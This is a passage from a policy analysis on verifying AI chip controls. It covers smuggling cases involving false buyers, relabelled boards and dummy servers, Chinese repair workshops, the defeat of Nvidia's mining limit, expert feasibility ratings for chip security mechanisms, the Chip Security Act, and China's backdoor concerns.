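Many alleged smugglers seem not to have needed to alter anything. On 1 October 2026, US agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a California computer company. *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (US Department of Justice, 2026) values the servers he allegedly smuggled at over $300 million. Prosecutors allege that Lui and others sent them to China through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024, using documents that named permitted buyers and destinations (Kovar, *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, 2026). Lui's company allegedly received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping firms in ten months.

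In another case, made public in March 2026, the US Department of Justice alleges that Zheng, Kelly and English used Thai companies as the supposed buyers of servers bound for China. Nvidia responded that the would-be smugglers had failed its checks on buyers and received no processors from it, according to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*.

False labels appear in a group of cases that American officials call Operation Gatekeeper. According to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, the Texas businessman Alan Hao Hsu and his company pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025. Hsu and others had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. The court set Hsu's sentencing for February 2026. Prosecutors charged Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan separately.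 By early 2026, both had pleaded not guilty and faced a jury trial in Houston.

The Wire China, a business magazine, describes how the method changed. Hsu bought the chips from the computer maker Lenovo, which says Hsu falsified the buyer's identity. The first order, for 60 baseboards (circuit boards that hold up to eight chips each), reached Hong Kong through New York and Singapore. A later order was for 300 baseboards with 2,400 chips, but officials stopped its first shipment, of 32 baseboards, in Atlanta in February 2025.

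After that, the conspirators allegedly began disguising the boards. Workers at warehouses around New York covered barcodes and Nvidia labels with new ones for an invented brand, "SANDKYAN". Investigators found five relabelled shipments, which the exporters declared as "adapters" and sent to Canada, probably on their way to China.

The disguise was superficial. Federal agents seized one batch in May 2025, and the intended recipients, who thought someone had stolen it, allegedly offered $1 million to get it back. They first sent a team, which opened the "SANDKYAN" boxes, compared the contents with photographs of Nvidia products and was satisfied. A trained inspector could presumably have done the same. Such a comparison identifies the model but not the individual chip, and it would not reveal tampering with the circuits.

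A false label can also draw attention. Fox's *Criminal Complaint* (2025), a Commerce Department agent's sworn statement against Yuan, describes a separate batch of chips whose Nvidia labels an associate wanted replaced with fake ones. Yuan allegedly told a subordinate not to attach the fake labels because they could cause problems. The subordinate, who later cooperated with investigators, removed the Nvidia labels and left the chips unmarked. An inspector with a chip registry would find fake or missing labels suspicious, but a customs officer looking at a declaration for adapters might not.

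A tip on 10 May 2025, rather than an inspection, led agents to the relabelled boards in the New Jersey warehouse. Two days later, an undercover agent saw people changing labels there. Agents seized more than $30 million worth of equipment the next day, according to Covering Katy, a local news site. The case supports Baker's inclusion of human sources among the layers of defence, but it does not show how often such tips arrive.

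### Dummy servers shown to inspectors

The case linked to the server maker Super Micro Computer involves fake servers with labels that looked right. In March 2026, prosecutors charged the company's co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, the Taiwan sales manager Ruei-Tsang Chang and the contractor Ting-Wei Sun. Sun pleaded guilty to four counts on 8 October, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026).

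Sun is due to be sentenced in September 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and his trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027 (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*). Chang has not appeared in court. Super Micro is not a defendant. The details that follow come from the indictment and remain allegations.

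A company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* says a logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. In August 2025, the group set out dummy servers in a rented warehouse for the manufacturer's auditors. It later used some of the dummies for a Commerce Department inspection, after preparing them with a hair dryer and serial-number stickers. Surveillance cameras in the warehouse recorded the preparations.

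Lui allegedly paid about $7.6 million for 27 servers, or roughly $280,000 each. At that price, $2.5 billion would buy around 8,900 servers, which would hold about 71,000 chips at eight per server. Some of the servers in the Super Micro case were newer and probably more expensive, but even at twice the price, the total would be about 35,000 chips. Both totals are within the 10,000 to 100,000 chips that Baker takes as enough for a serious violation.

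The conspirators allegedly diverted at least $510 million worth of servers between late April and mid-May 2025. By the same rough calculation, that is between 7,000 and 14,500 chips in about three weeks. An annual inspection could find them missing, but only long after they had reached their destination.

An inspector should have been able to catch this deception easily by turning a server on, because a dummy has no working chip and cannot sign a random number. If nine-tenths of the servers in a warehouse were dummies, two picked at random would have a 99% chance of including at least one. But a server with eight AI chips can draw around 10 kilowatts, more than an ordinary warehouse socket supplies, so inspectors would have to bring equipment that could start a single board or chip, or take a sample to a laboratory.

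The table compares these two checks on the deceptions in the cases above, and adds altered firmware, which does not appear in them.

| Deception | Reading the label | Asking the chip for a signature |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine chip, false buyer | No use | Useful if a registry records the rightful owner and place |
| Genuine chip, false brand | Reveals an unfamiliar product | Reveals the true identity |
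| Dummy with a plausible serial number | No use | Reveals the dummy |
| Genuine chip with altered firmware | No use | Useful only with a sound measurement of the firmware |

### How far the cases can be generalised

Prosecutions establish a minimum amount of smuggling only if the allegations are true. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the diversion of AI chips to China and other unauthorised countries indisputable but its exact volume unknown. Without that volume, nobody can calculate what share of smugglers the authorities catch.

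The smugglers who are caught may also be unusually careless. Gong allegedly coordinated the relabelling in a group chat with 20 to 30 members, and Sun allegedly prepared the dummies in view of a camera. A more careful group would be less likely to appear in court records, and a well-run state programme might never appear in them.

Most of the defendants were traders, brokers or company managers who wanted working chips to sell. Damaging a chip or changing its circuits would have lowered its value. They also had little reason to steal keys, because inspectors in these cases apparently did not use the keys to verify a chip's identity. The court documents therefore do not show whether the keys inside current chips are hard to extract. If inspectors began to rely on signatures, smugglers would have a new reason to attack the keys.

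The cases show that people will go to considerable trouble to pass an inspection, since making or buying thousands of convincing replicas takes money, planning and storage space. They also show that a printed serial number offers almost no protection against anyone willing to move a sticker, a point that previously rested mostly on reasoning from first principles.

### Repair and modification in China

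Nvidia says it does not support or repair restricted products, so owners of smuggled chips have to have them repaired elsewhere. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small firms in the Chinese city of Shenzhen specialised in repairing Nvidia's AI chips, mainly H100s and A100s. One firm could repair up to 500 chips a month and tested them in a room with space for 256 servers, under conditions like those in a customer's data centre. It charged 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) per chip.

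These are legitimate skills, and nobody has reported that the workshops disable security features. But the workshops weaken the assumption that only a state could handle AI hardware in large numbers. One workshop handling 500 chips a month would need 20 months for 10,000. At its repair prices, the work would cost $14 million to $28 million, less than a tenth of the chips' value at $30,000 each. A dozen workshops of that size could finish in under two months.

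This estimate applies to changes that resemble a repair, such as replacing a component on the board or moving a processor to another board. Changes inside the die need much more expensive equipment and far more time, so Ansari's point about the cost of probing or editing chips one at a time still holds for them. Ordinary repair shops could therefore alter a required feature on the board, but not one on the die.

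A more drastic modification doubles the memory of the RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card whose export to China the United States has restricted since late 2023. Workshops in China remove the processor from Nvidia's 24-gigabyte card, solder it to a new circuit board with 48 gigabytes, and sell the result for AI work. The modified cards start and can use all the memory, so neither the processor nor its firmware prevents the change.

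A processor moved to another board keeps its identity, but a seal or separate security processor on the old board would stay behind. Component pairing would be the natural defence, though owners of smuggled cards would have a strong reason to defeat it.

Adding memory to data-centre chips this way is harder. Their high-bandwidth memory sits beside the die inside the package, and replacing it would require equipment more like a packaging plant's than a repair shop's. The RTX 4090 case is therefore good evidence about tampering with features on boards, but weak evidence about tampering with features inside packages.

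Repairs also make damage harder to interpret. A used AI chip may have solder marks, a different board or replaced parts because somebody mended it. Inspectors would raise many false alarms if they treated all such signs as tampering, while ignoring them would let a Prover pass off real alterations as repairs. Agreements could limit repairs to authorised workshops that record each part, but this would help only with chips whose owners wanted to comply.

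### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia has already tried to restrict what customers do with its processors. In February 2021, it announced that its new RTX 3060 graphics card would detect the calculations used to mine the cryptocurrency Ether and run them at about half speed. Miners had been buying up graphics cards, and Nvidia wanted to leave more for gamers. A company spokesman said a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and its firmware would prevent anyone from removing the limit.

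Within a month, Nvidia accidentally released a test version of the driver that lifted the limit on the RTX 3060. The company withdrew the driver, but people had already copied it. Nvidia put a revised limit on other cards from May 2021. By August, independent mining software could run the limited cards at about 70% of their full mining speed. In May 2022, about 15 months after Nvidia first announced the limit, the mining company NiceHash released software that restored full speed.

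The accidental release is the most relevant part for AI chips because the miners did not have to break the handshake. The maker had approved software without the restriction. A required feature on an AI chip could fail in the same way if its manufacturer signed faulty firmware. Rollback protection would let the manufacturer block the faulty version later, but only on chips that had received the update, and a Prover would have a strong incentive to refuse the update.

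Makers also have to protect their signing keys. In February 2022, intruders stole data from Nvidia and demanded, among other things, that it remove the mining limit. They published two of its code-signing certificates, which others then used to make malicious software look like Nvidia's. These certificates were for Windows software and could not be used to sign chip firmware. A stolen firmware key would be far more damaging to an agreement, because every chip that trusted it would accept the attacker's firmware as genuine.

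In some respects, mining was a harsher test than an AI agreement would be. Each of the cards' many owners could profit immediately by removing the limit, and a single program worked for all of them. They risked no penalty, because no inspector would examine their cards. Advanced AI chips have fewer owners, who would have more to lose if a Verifier caught them.

In other respects, the test was mild. The attackers were mostly hobbyists and small companies, and a graphics card that mined at full speed was worth far less to them than a secret cluster of AI chips might be to a state. The limit also had to last only until September 2022, when Ethereum, the network behind Ether, stopped using mining. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a new feature would take several years to spread through the stock of AI chips. A protection that lasted only 15 months could therefore fail before most of the chips in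 use had it.

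## What experts and lawmakers conclude about feasibility

Nobody has built and tested a complete system for checking the integrity of AI chips, so governments that want one have to rely partly on expert judgement. The three fullest assessments draw on interviews, quick estimates and a review of published work. They agree that inspectors could soon start counting and identifying chips, and that protection strong enough to resist tampering by a state will take years to develop. Experts disagree about whether that protection should be in the chip, around it or in separate devices.

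### RAND's interviews and six obstacles

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which Baker's team wrote for the American research institute RAND, draws on published research and 18 interviews with specialists in computer security, hardware, machine learning, AI policy and international relations. The researchers asked them to point out errors in the findings or to answer narrower technical questions. The interviews were a check on the team's analysis rather than a poll, so they can't show what share of experts think secure AI chips are feasible.

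The team concluded that the security features of current and next-generation AI chips would probably not be robust. It listed six obstacles to trusting them:

| Obstacle | Evidence or reasoning |
|---|---|
| Mixed track record | In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module, but iPhones have become much harder to break into |
| Poor security practices | Academics said that chip companies rarely ask leading laboratories to attack their products |
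| Conflict between speed and security | One expert said it was very difficult to persuade companies to give up performance for security |
| Untrusted suppliers | The Verifier may distrust the designer or the factory, especially in an agreement between the United States and China |
| Untrusted surroundings | The Prover may control the building and the network |
| Flaws that nobody can repair | Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion |

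Companies could improve their record by changing their practices, but the paper treats the other four obstacles as inherent. With more effort, chipmakers might therefore make much better chips and still not persuade a rival state to rely on them.

In six of the interviews, experts favoured giving security functions their own region of the chip, which would be simpler to protect. Nvidia's leading chips used a more general-purpose processor for these functions. However, one of these experts said that researchers had broken every separate security module they had obtained. A separate region would make attacks harder, but an agreement would still need a plan for responding to successful attacks.

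The evidence on past failures is one-sided because researchers seldom publish attacks that don't work. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies, but the count alone does not show how many would have let an owner disable a required feature. The RAND team accepts that existing features may prove secure enough.

### Two sets of feasibility ratings

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, rates dozens of mechanisms and estimates how long each would take to design and introduce. A "high" rating means they knew of no major technical hurdle. "Medium" means some innovation is needed, but fewer than 200 experts could probably manage it in a year. The estimates assume political will comparable to that behind the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Scher and Thiergart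 call the estimates quick and preliminary, and have low confidence in most of them.

Ansari reviewed research published between 2022 and 2026 and rated 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Each rating reflects the most advanced publicly documented version of the mechanism, and Ansari took the more cautious view where sources disagreed.

| Mechanism | *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | Ansari |
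|---|---|---|
| Inspection of data centres | High, under 1 year | Currently deployable |
| Chip registry | High, under 1 year | Near-term |
| Location checks by timing signals | High, 2–4 years | Near-term |
| Chip identity based on a key or PUF | High, 1–3 years | No separate rating |
| Tamper-evident chips | High, 1–5 years | No separate rating, but the recommended standard |
| Tamper-proof chips | Medium, 1–5 years | No separate rating |
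| Sealed enclosure with a guarantee processor | Medium, 2–5 years | Requires research and development |
| Licences that a chip needs in order to run | Medium, 1–3 years on current chips | Requires research and development |

The two scales are more compatible than they appear from their labels. Ansari uses "requires research and development" for a mechanism that is plausible but has no working prototype. That description could also fit a mechanism that 200 experts could build in a year.

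Experts disagree mainly about how long this would take. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the more ambitious on-chip mechanisms, and that these would take another four years to spread widely, for a total of 5.5 to 8 years. Scher and Thiergart say only that new chips would take more than a year to make up most of the stock. They assume emergency-level political will, which may explain part of the gap, since a determined government could order owners to retire older chips early.

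Their paper is dated November 2024, so the shortest of the estimated periods have already passed. This doesn't refute the estimates, because no government has made the effort they assume. On Ansari's slower timetable, control over chip production may spread to more countries before the mechanisms are ready, which would make it harder to require every manufacturer to include them.

Ansari argues that tamper-evidence is the right standard. Against companies and criminal groups, protection need only make cheating more expensive than compliance. A state can probably defeat any protection on a few chips, so the aim should be to ensure that its tampering leaves evidence. Scher and Thiergart's ratings support this choice, since they rate tamper-evident chips as more feasible than tamper-proof ones. However, their "high" rating is for a combination of seals, packaging, video surveillance and possibly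 remote attestation, so it does not mean that any one of these would be enough.

Scher and Thiergart also expect that inspectors can easily check for tampering if the chips have good tamper-evident protection. That condition is hard to meet, given the Los Alamos results on seals, and Ansari's standard also depends on an examination that nobody has yet developed.

Scher and Thiergart thank Baker for feedback and cite his research, and Ansari's review also covers Baker's earlier work. The three assessments are therefore not independent, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were.

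### Building the features into the chip

An on-chip feature can observe the chip's work directly, while external devices have to infer it from network traffic or power use, which leaves room for error and deception. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* concludes that on-chip features could eventually have the smallest margins of error of any approach.

They could also be hard to remove. Ansari describes a design by Petrie that spreads 10,000 small security blocks across the die. Each block disables a piece of logic that the chip needs unless the chip has a valid licence. At up to 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would use about 0.5% of the transistors in an H100. An attacker who disabled one block would still have to deal with the others. But Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors per block would be enough once designers added defences against attackers who measure the chip's power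 use or disturb its voltage.

The main objection is that the same chip would do the work and check it. Each security improvement might slow the chip, delay its release or require a different supplier, and a flaw discovered later could affect millions of chips. The RAND team thinks that without a major effort, on-chip mechanisms will probably have design flaws that nobody can repair.

It is also unclear who would trust such a chip. If an American company designed it, China would have to trust that the security blocks contained no hidden means of control, and the United States would have the same concern about a Chinese design. Transferring the authority to approve firmware from the chip's vendor to the Verifier would partly address this. The vendor could then no longer secretly approve firmware without the required feature, but the circuits could still contain a backdoor. To check for one,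 the two sides would have to examine the design and compare it with the silicon, which is not yet possible for a whole AI chip.

### Enclosing chips that already exist

Supporters of enclosures argue that an agreement may be needed sooner than the world's AI chips can be replaced. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that developing a separate processor and sealed enclosure to verify a chip's location would take one to two years. Mass-producing them and fitting them to existing chips would take about another year.

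A separate processor beside the AI chip could be far slower than the chip itself, which would make it easier to manufacture. Two rival states could also examine its simpler design more thoroughly. Scher and Thiergart nevertheless expect that features on the AI chip itself could be more secure after perhaps three to five years.

Retrofitting chips that have already been sold is difficult because someone has to find them first. The Verifier would depend on owners' reports, intelligence and whistleblowers, and an owner who planned to cheat could leave some chips unreported. Fitting the enclosures would also require temporary access to every chip, and the engineering problems of heat, repairs and false alarms remain.

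An enclosure reduces the problem of trust but does not remove it. Each side would need to be confident that the other had not built a backdoor into the processor or left a weak point in the enclosure. They would have to examine far less circuitry than an AI chip contains, but a single flaw might expose the keys of every enclosure of that design.

### Avoiding reliance on the Prover's chips

The RAND team makes a different case for separate devices, such as network taps that record traffic and sensors that measure power. Since these devices do not have to run AI models, their designers can put security first and choose suppliers accordingly. Owners could add them to existing chips, and both sides could examine them. Open-source designs may also receive more scrutiny. One interviewee described a laboratory that runs 90% of its test attacks on open-source hardware because it is easier to study.

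The paper also lists the drawbacks. Monitoring all the traffic between AI chips would require manufacturers to redesign the networking hardware around them, some of which shares a package with the chip. Precise measurements might require a device for every chip; one per rack would be far cheaper but would leave more uncertainty about what each chip was doing. A Prover would also worry that the devices might be used for spying, so it would have to inspect them and restrict what they could transmit.

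Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, goes further and recommends that researchers largely stop trying to make complex chips that two rival states can both trust. According to Cankaya, arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build mutually trusted electronics for nuclear treaties, and have failed with anything beyond extremely simple chips. The proposed system would let each side rely on its own hardware:

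1. A simple network tap reads the traffic entering and leaving a group of AI servers. It computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of each batch of data.
2. The tap sends the hashes to the Verifier, but not the data. The Prover keeps the data or the means to reproduce it.
3. A fibre splitter gives the Prover a copy of everything the tap sends. The Prover recomputes the hashes to confirm that the tap has not leaked anything else.
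4. Later, the Verifier chooses some hashes at random. The Prover must enter the matching data into an isolated set of computers inside the data centre.
5. Each side's own computers check the data against the hashes and rerun the work. They release a result only if they agree.

Both sides would need to trust only simple optical components. A basic splitter is made of fused glass fibres, which an examiner can inspect under a microscope. If the Prover altered its AI chips to do forbidden work, this should produce traffic that could not have come from the declared activity.

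This is a strong answer to the problem of trust, but it makes security depend much more on the building and less on the chip. A hidden cable or radio link could carry data past the tap, so guards, cameras and sensors would have to watch for one. Cankaya accepts this, and thinks full protection against tampering by a highly capable adversary is unlikely in the near future without physical monitoring. The taps would also miss the very fast traffic between AI chips, which is expensive to intercept, so checking the work would depend on rerunning it accurately.

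Cankaya bases these judgements on research experience and conversations with security experts, and published the draft to invite corrections. The draft does not cover secure installation of the system, and Cankaya calls its account of possible attacks underdeveloped. The cost figures are goals rather than estimates based on a working system. Cankaya would like the system to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. For 10 million chips at $30,000 each, that would be less than $30 billion, and ideally less than $3 billion.

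Even if separate devices worked well, the Verifier would still need to identify chips, because a tap cannot detect a chip in an undeclared building. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore proposes combining separate devices with a chain of custody and hard-to-copy identifiers. The dispute is mainly about whether to require protective features on AI chips, not whether each chip should have an identifier.

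Feasibility also depends partly on timing. The RAND team suggests that states could begin with methods that are closer to ready and add more secure chips later. Cankaya wants a system that states could install within weeks or months, so even a good chip is of little use for that purpose if it is years away.

### The Chip Security Act

American lawmakers have been working on the narrower problem of exported chips that end up in countries where US law forbids them. Eight members of the House of Representatives from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The bill would have required companies to add location-verification technology to chips before exporting them, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025).

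The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 is broader. It defines a chip security mechanism as a "software-, firmware-, or hardware-enabled security mechanism or a physical security mechanism" (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). One of its examples is a periodic audit or inventory at the buyer's approved site. An exporter might therefore comply without changing the chip, if the Commerce Department accepted audits as sufficient.

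Within a year of the bill becoming law, the department would have to require a mechanism that can reliably show whether a chip has been illegally diverted. This duty applies only as far as is practicable, and only to techniques that are already feasible and appropriate on the day the law takes effect. The department could therefore require location software that works on current chips, but probably not a tamper-responding enclosure that nobody has yet developed.

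The requirement would cover only chips that companies export or transfer within a foreign country, so it would exclude chips that stay in the United States and those already abroad that don't change hands. It also would not require the mechanism to show that a usage log or a limit on links between chips still works. The bill is therefore a step towards tracking chips that stops short of a general rule on chip integrity.

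Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or unannounced. The objection is sound, since owners can prepare for predictable audits, but the wording would still allow the Commerce Department to choose random inspections.

The version introduced in 2025 would also have required companies with an export licence to tell the Commerce Department promptly if they received credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user, or had been the target of actual or attempted tampering, such as disabling or spoofing the location check. Evidence of tampering would therefore be useful even when it did not reveal who was responsible. But exporters would have to report only what they learned, and a company that had lost contact with a chip after selling it might learn very little.

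The bill's sponsors have been cautious about remote control. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the draft avoids mandatory "kill switches" and would prohibit features that weaken cybersecurity or disable a chip without due process. The draft defers more intrusive measures, such as slowing a chip down, until after a feasibility study.

By late 2026, supporters were trying to pass the Chip Security Act as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always approves. Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed a group of chip bills on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The compromise text of the defence bill, published on 8 December, includes the act, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026).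 Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) says the bill was due to go to the House Rules Committee on 9 December and then to both chambers for final votes. Bloomberg expected Congress to pass the new export controls within days, but they were not yet law on 9 December.

### The industry's objection and Nvidia's private view

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers, has questioned whether chip tracking is ready to be required by law. Technology and chip trade associations made a similar argument in a letter, according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the bill. The associations called the technology untested, said it needed years of further review and wanted companies to validate it on a global scale before the law took effect. The campaign group replied that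 this was circular, since nobody would deploy the technology worldwide without a requirement.

Representative Bill Foster, a former physicist who has designed computer chips, has long argued that tracking is practical. He told Reuters in 2025 that Nvidia's chips already contained much of the necessary technology, and independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed. According to a summary by Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review reported in November 2026 that Nvidia had privately told Foster the bill's tracking requirements were technically achievable. The campaign group also quotes Nvidia as saying that location verification by software is "technically feasible to develop".

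The method is simple in principle. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number and times the signed reply. No signal can travel faster than light, so a reply within a thousandth of a second means the device holding the key is no more than 150 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide system would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years.

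Both sides may therefore be right, because they are judging different things. Nvidia can probably build software that locates a chip whose owner cooperates. Getting a truthful answer is much harder when the owner has the chip in a workshop and wants to extract its key. A smuggler with the key could leave another device in the permitted country to respond in the chip's place. Nvidia's private assurance is good evidence that the basic function is feasible, but it doesn't show how well that function would resist tampering.

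The industry's demand for testing is reasonable if it leads to a trial with a deadline. A trial on cooperative companies' chips would reveal problems with cost and reliability, and a separate team could try to deceive the system. If lawmakers waited for worldwide use first, they would learn little about tampering, because honest owners have no reason to attempt it.

### China's questions to Nvidia

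In July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip designed to comply with American limits on exports to China. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips, as well as claims by American AI experts that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It asked Nvidia for an explanation and supporting documents, but did not publish technical evidence of a backdoor.

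Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. The following month, its chief security officer, David Reber, said the chips had no kill switches and should not have any. Reber argued that hackers and hostile states could exploit such a feature, and compared it to the Clipper chip, a 1990s American encryption device that gave the government a way to read private communications.

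Nvidia's denial is compatible with what it reportedly told Foster, since software can report a chip's location without letting anyone control the chip. But China's regulator had raised concerns about tracking as well as shutdown. The regulator also had no easy way to check the denial, because showing that a chip has no hidden function is an unsolved problem. A Verifier would face the same problem with a design from a rival state.

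The episode shows how a law in one country can make a later agreement harder. If the United States requires tracking features to enforce export controls, Chinese owners may assume that other security features on American chips also serve American interests. They would have much less reason to see a feature as a threat if both governments had examined and accepted it, even though it might be technically similar.

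### Why owners remove features they distrust

Owners who intend to obey the rules have little reason to tamper with a required feature they trust. But if they suspect that the feature lets a foreign government spy on the chip or switch it off, they have a motive to remove it as a security precaution.

This would make inspection results harder to interpret. Suppose that the owners of 10 million chips disabled a distrusted feature on 1% of them for security reasons, and that a Prover altered another 10,000 chips to do forbidden work. All 110,000 altered chips would breach the rule, but only about one in eleven would belong to the cheating Prover. That Prover could also claim to have altered its chips for security reasons.

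Distrust would weaken other safeguards too. Employees who might report their company for secretly training a forbidden model may be happy to help remove what they believe is a foreign backdoor. A government could openly pay engineers to study the feature, and their findings would also help anyone who wanted to cheat. Owners might also buy chips without the feature, even slower ones, which the Verifier could not monitor.

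A device that only records evidence is less threatening than one that can stop a chip from working, so choosing it can reduce this motive. Where an agreement does require licences, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that a small, known group of the Prover's own chips could issue them while the Verifier monitored those chips' communications. The Verifier would then know which chips had licences but could not withhold one, so it could not shut down a chip if it discovered a violation. It would have to rely on the agreement's other penalties.
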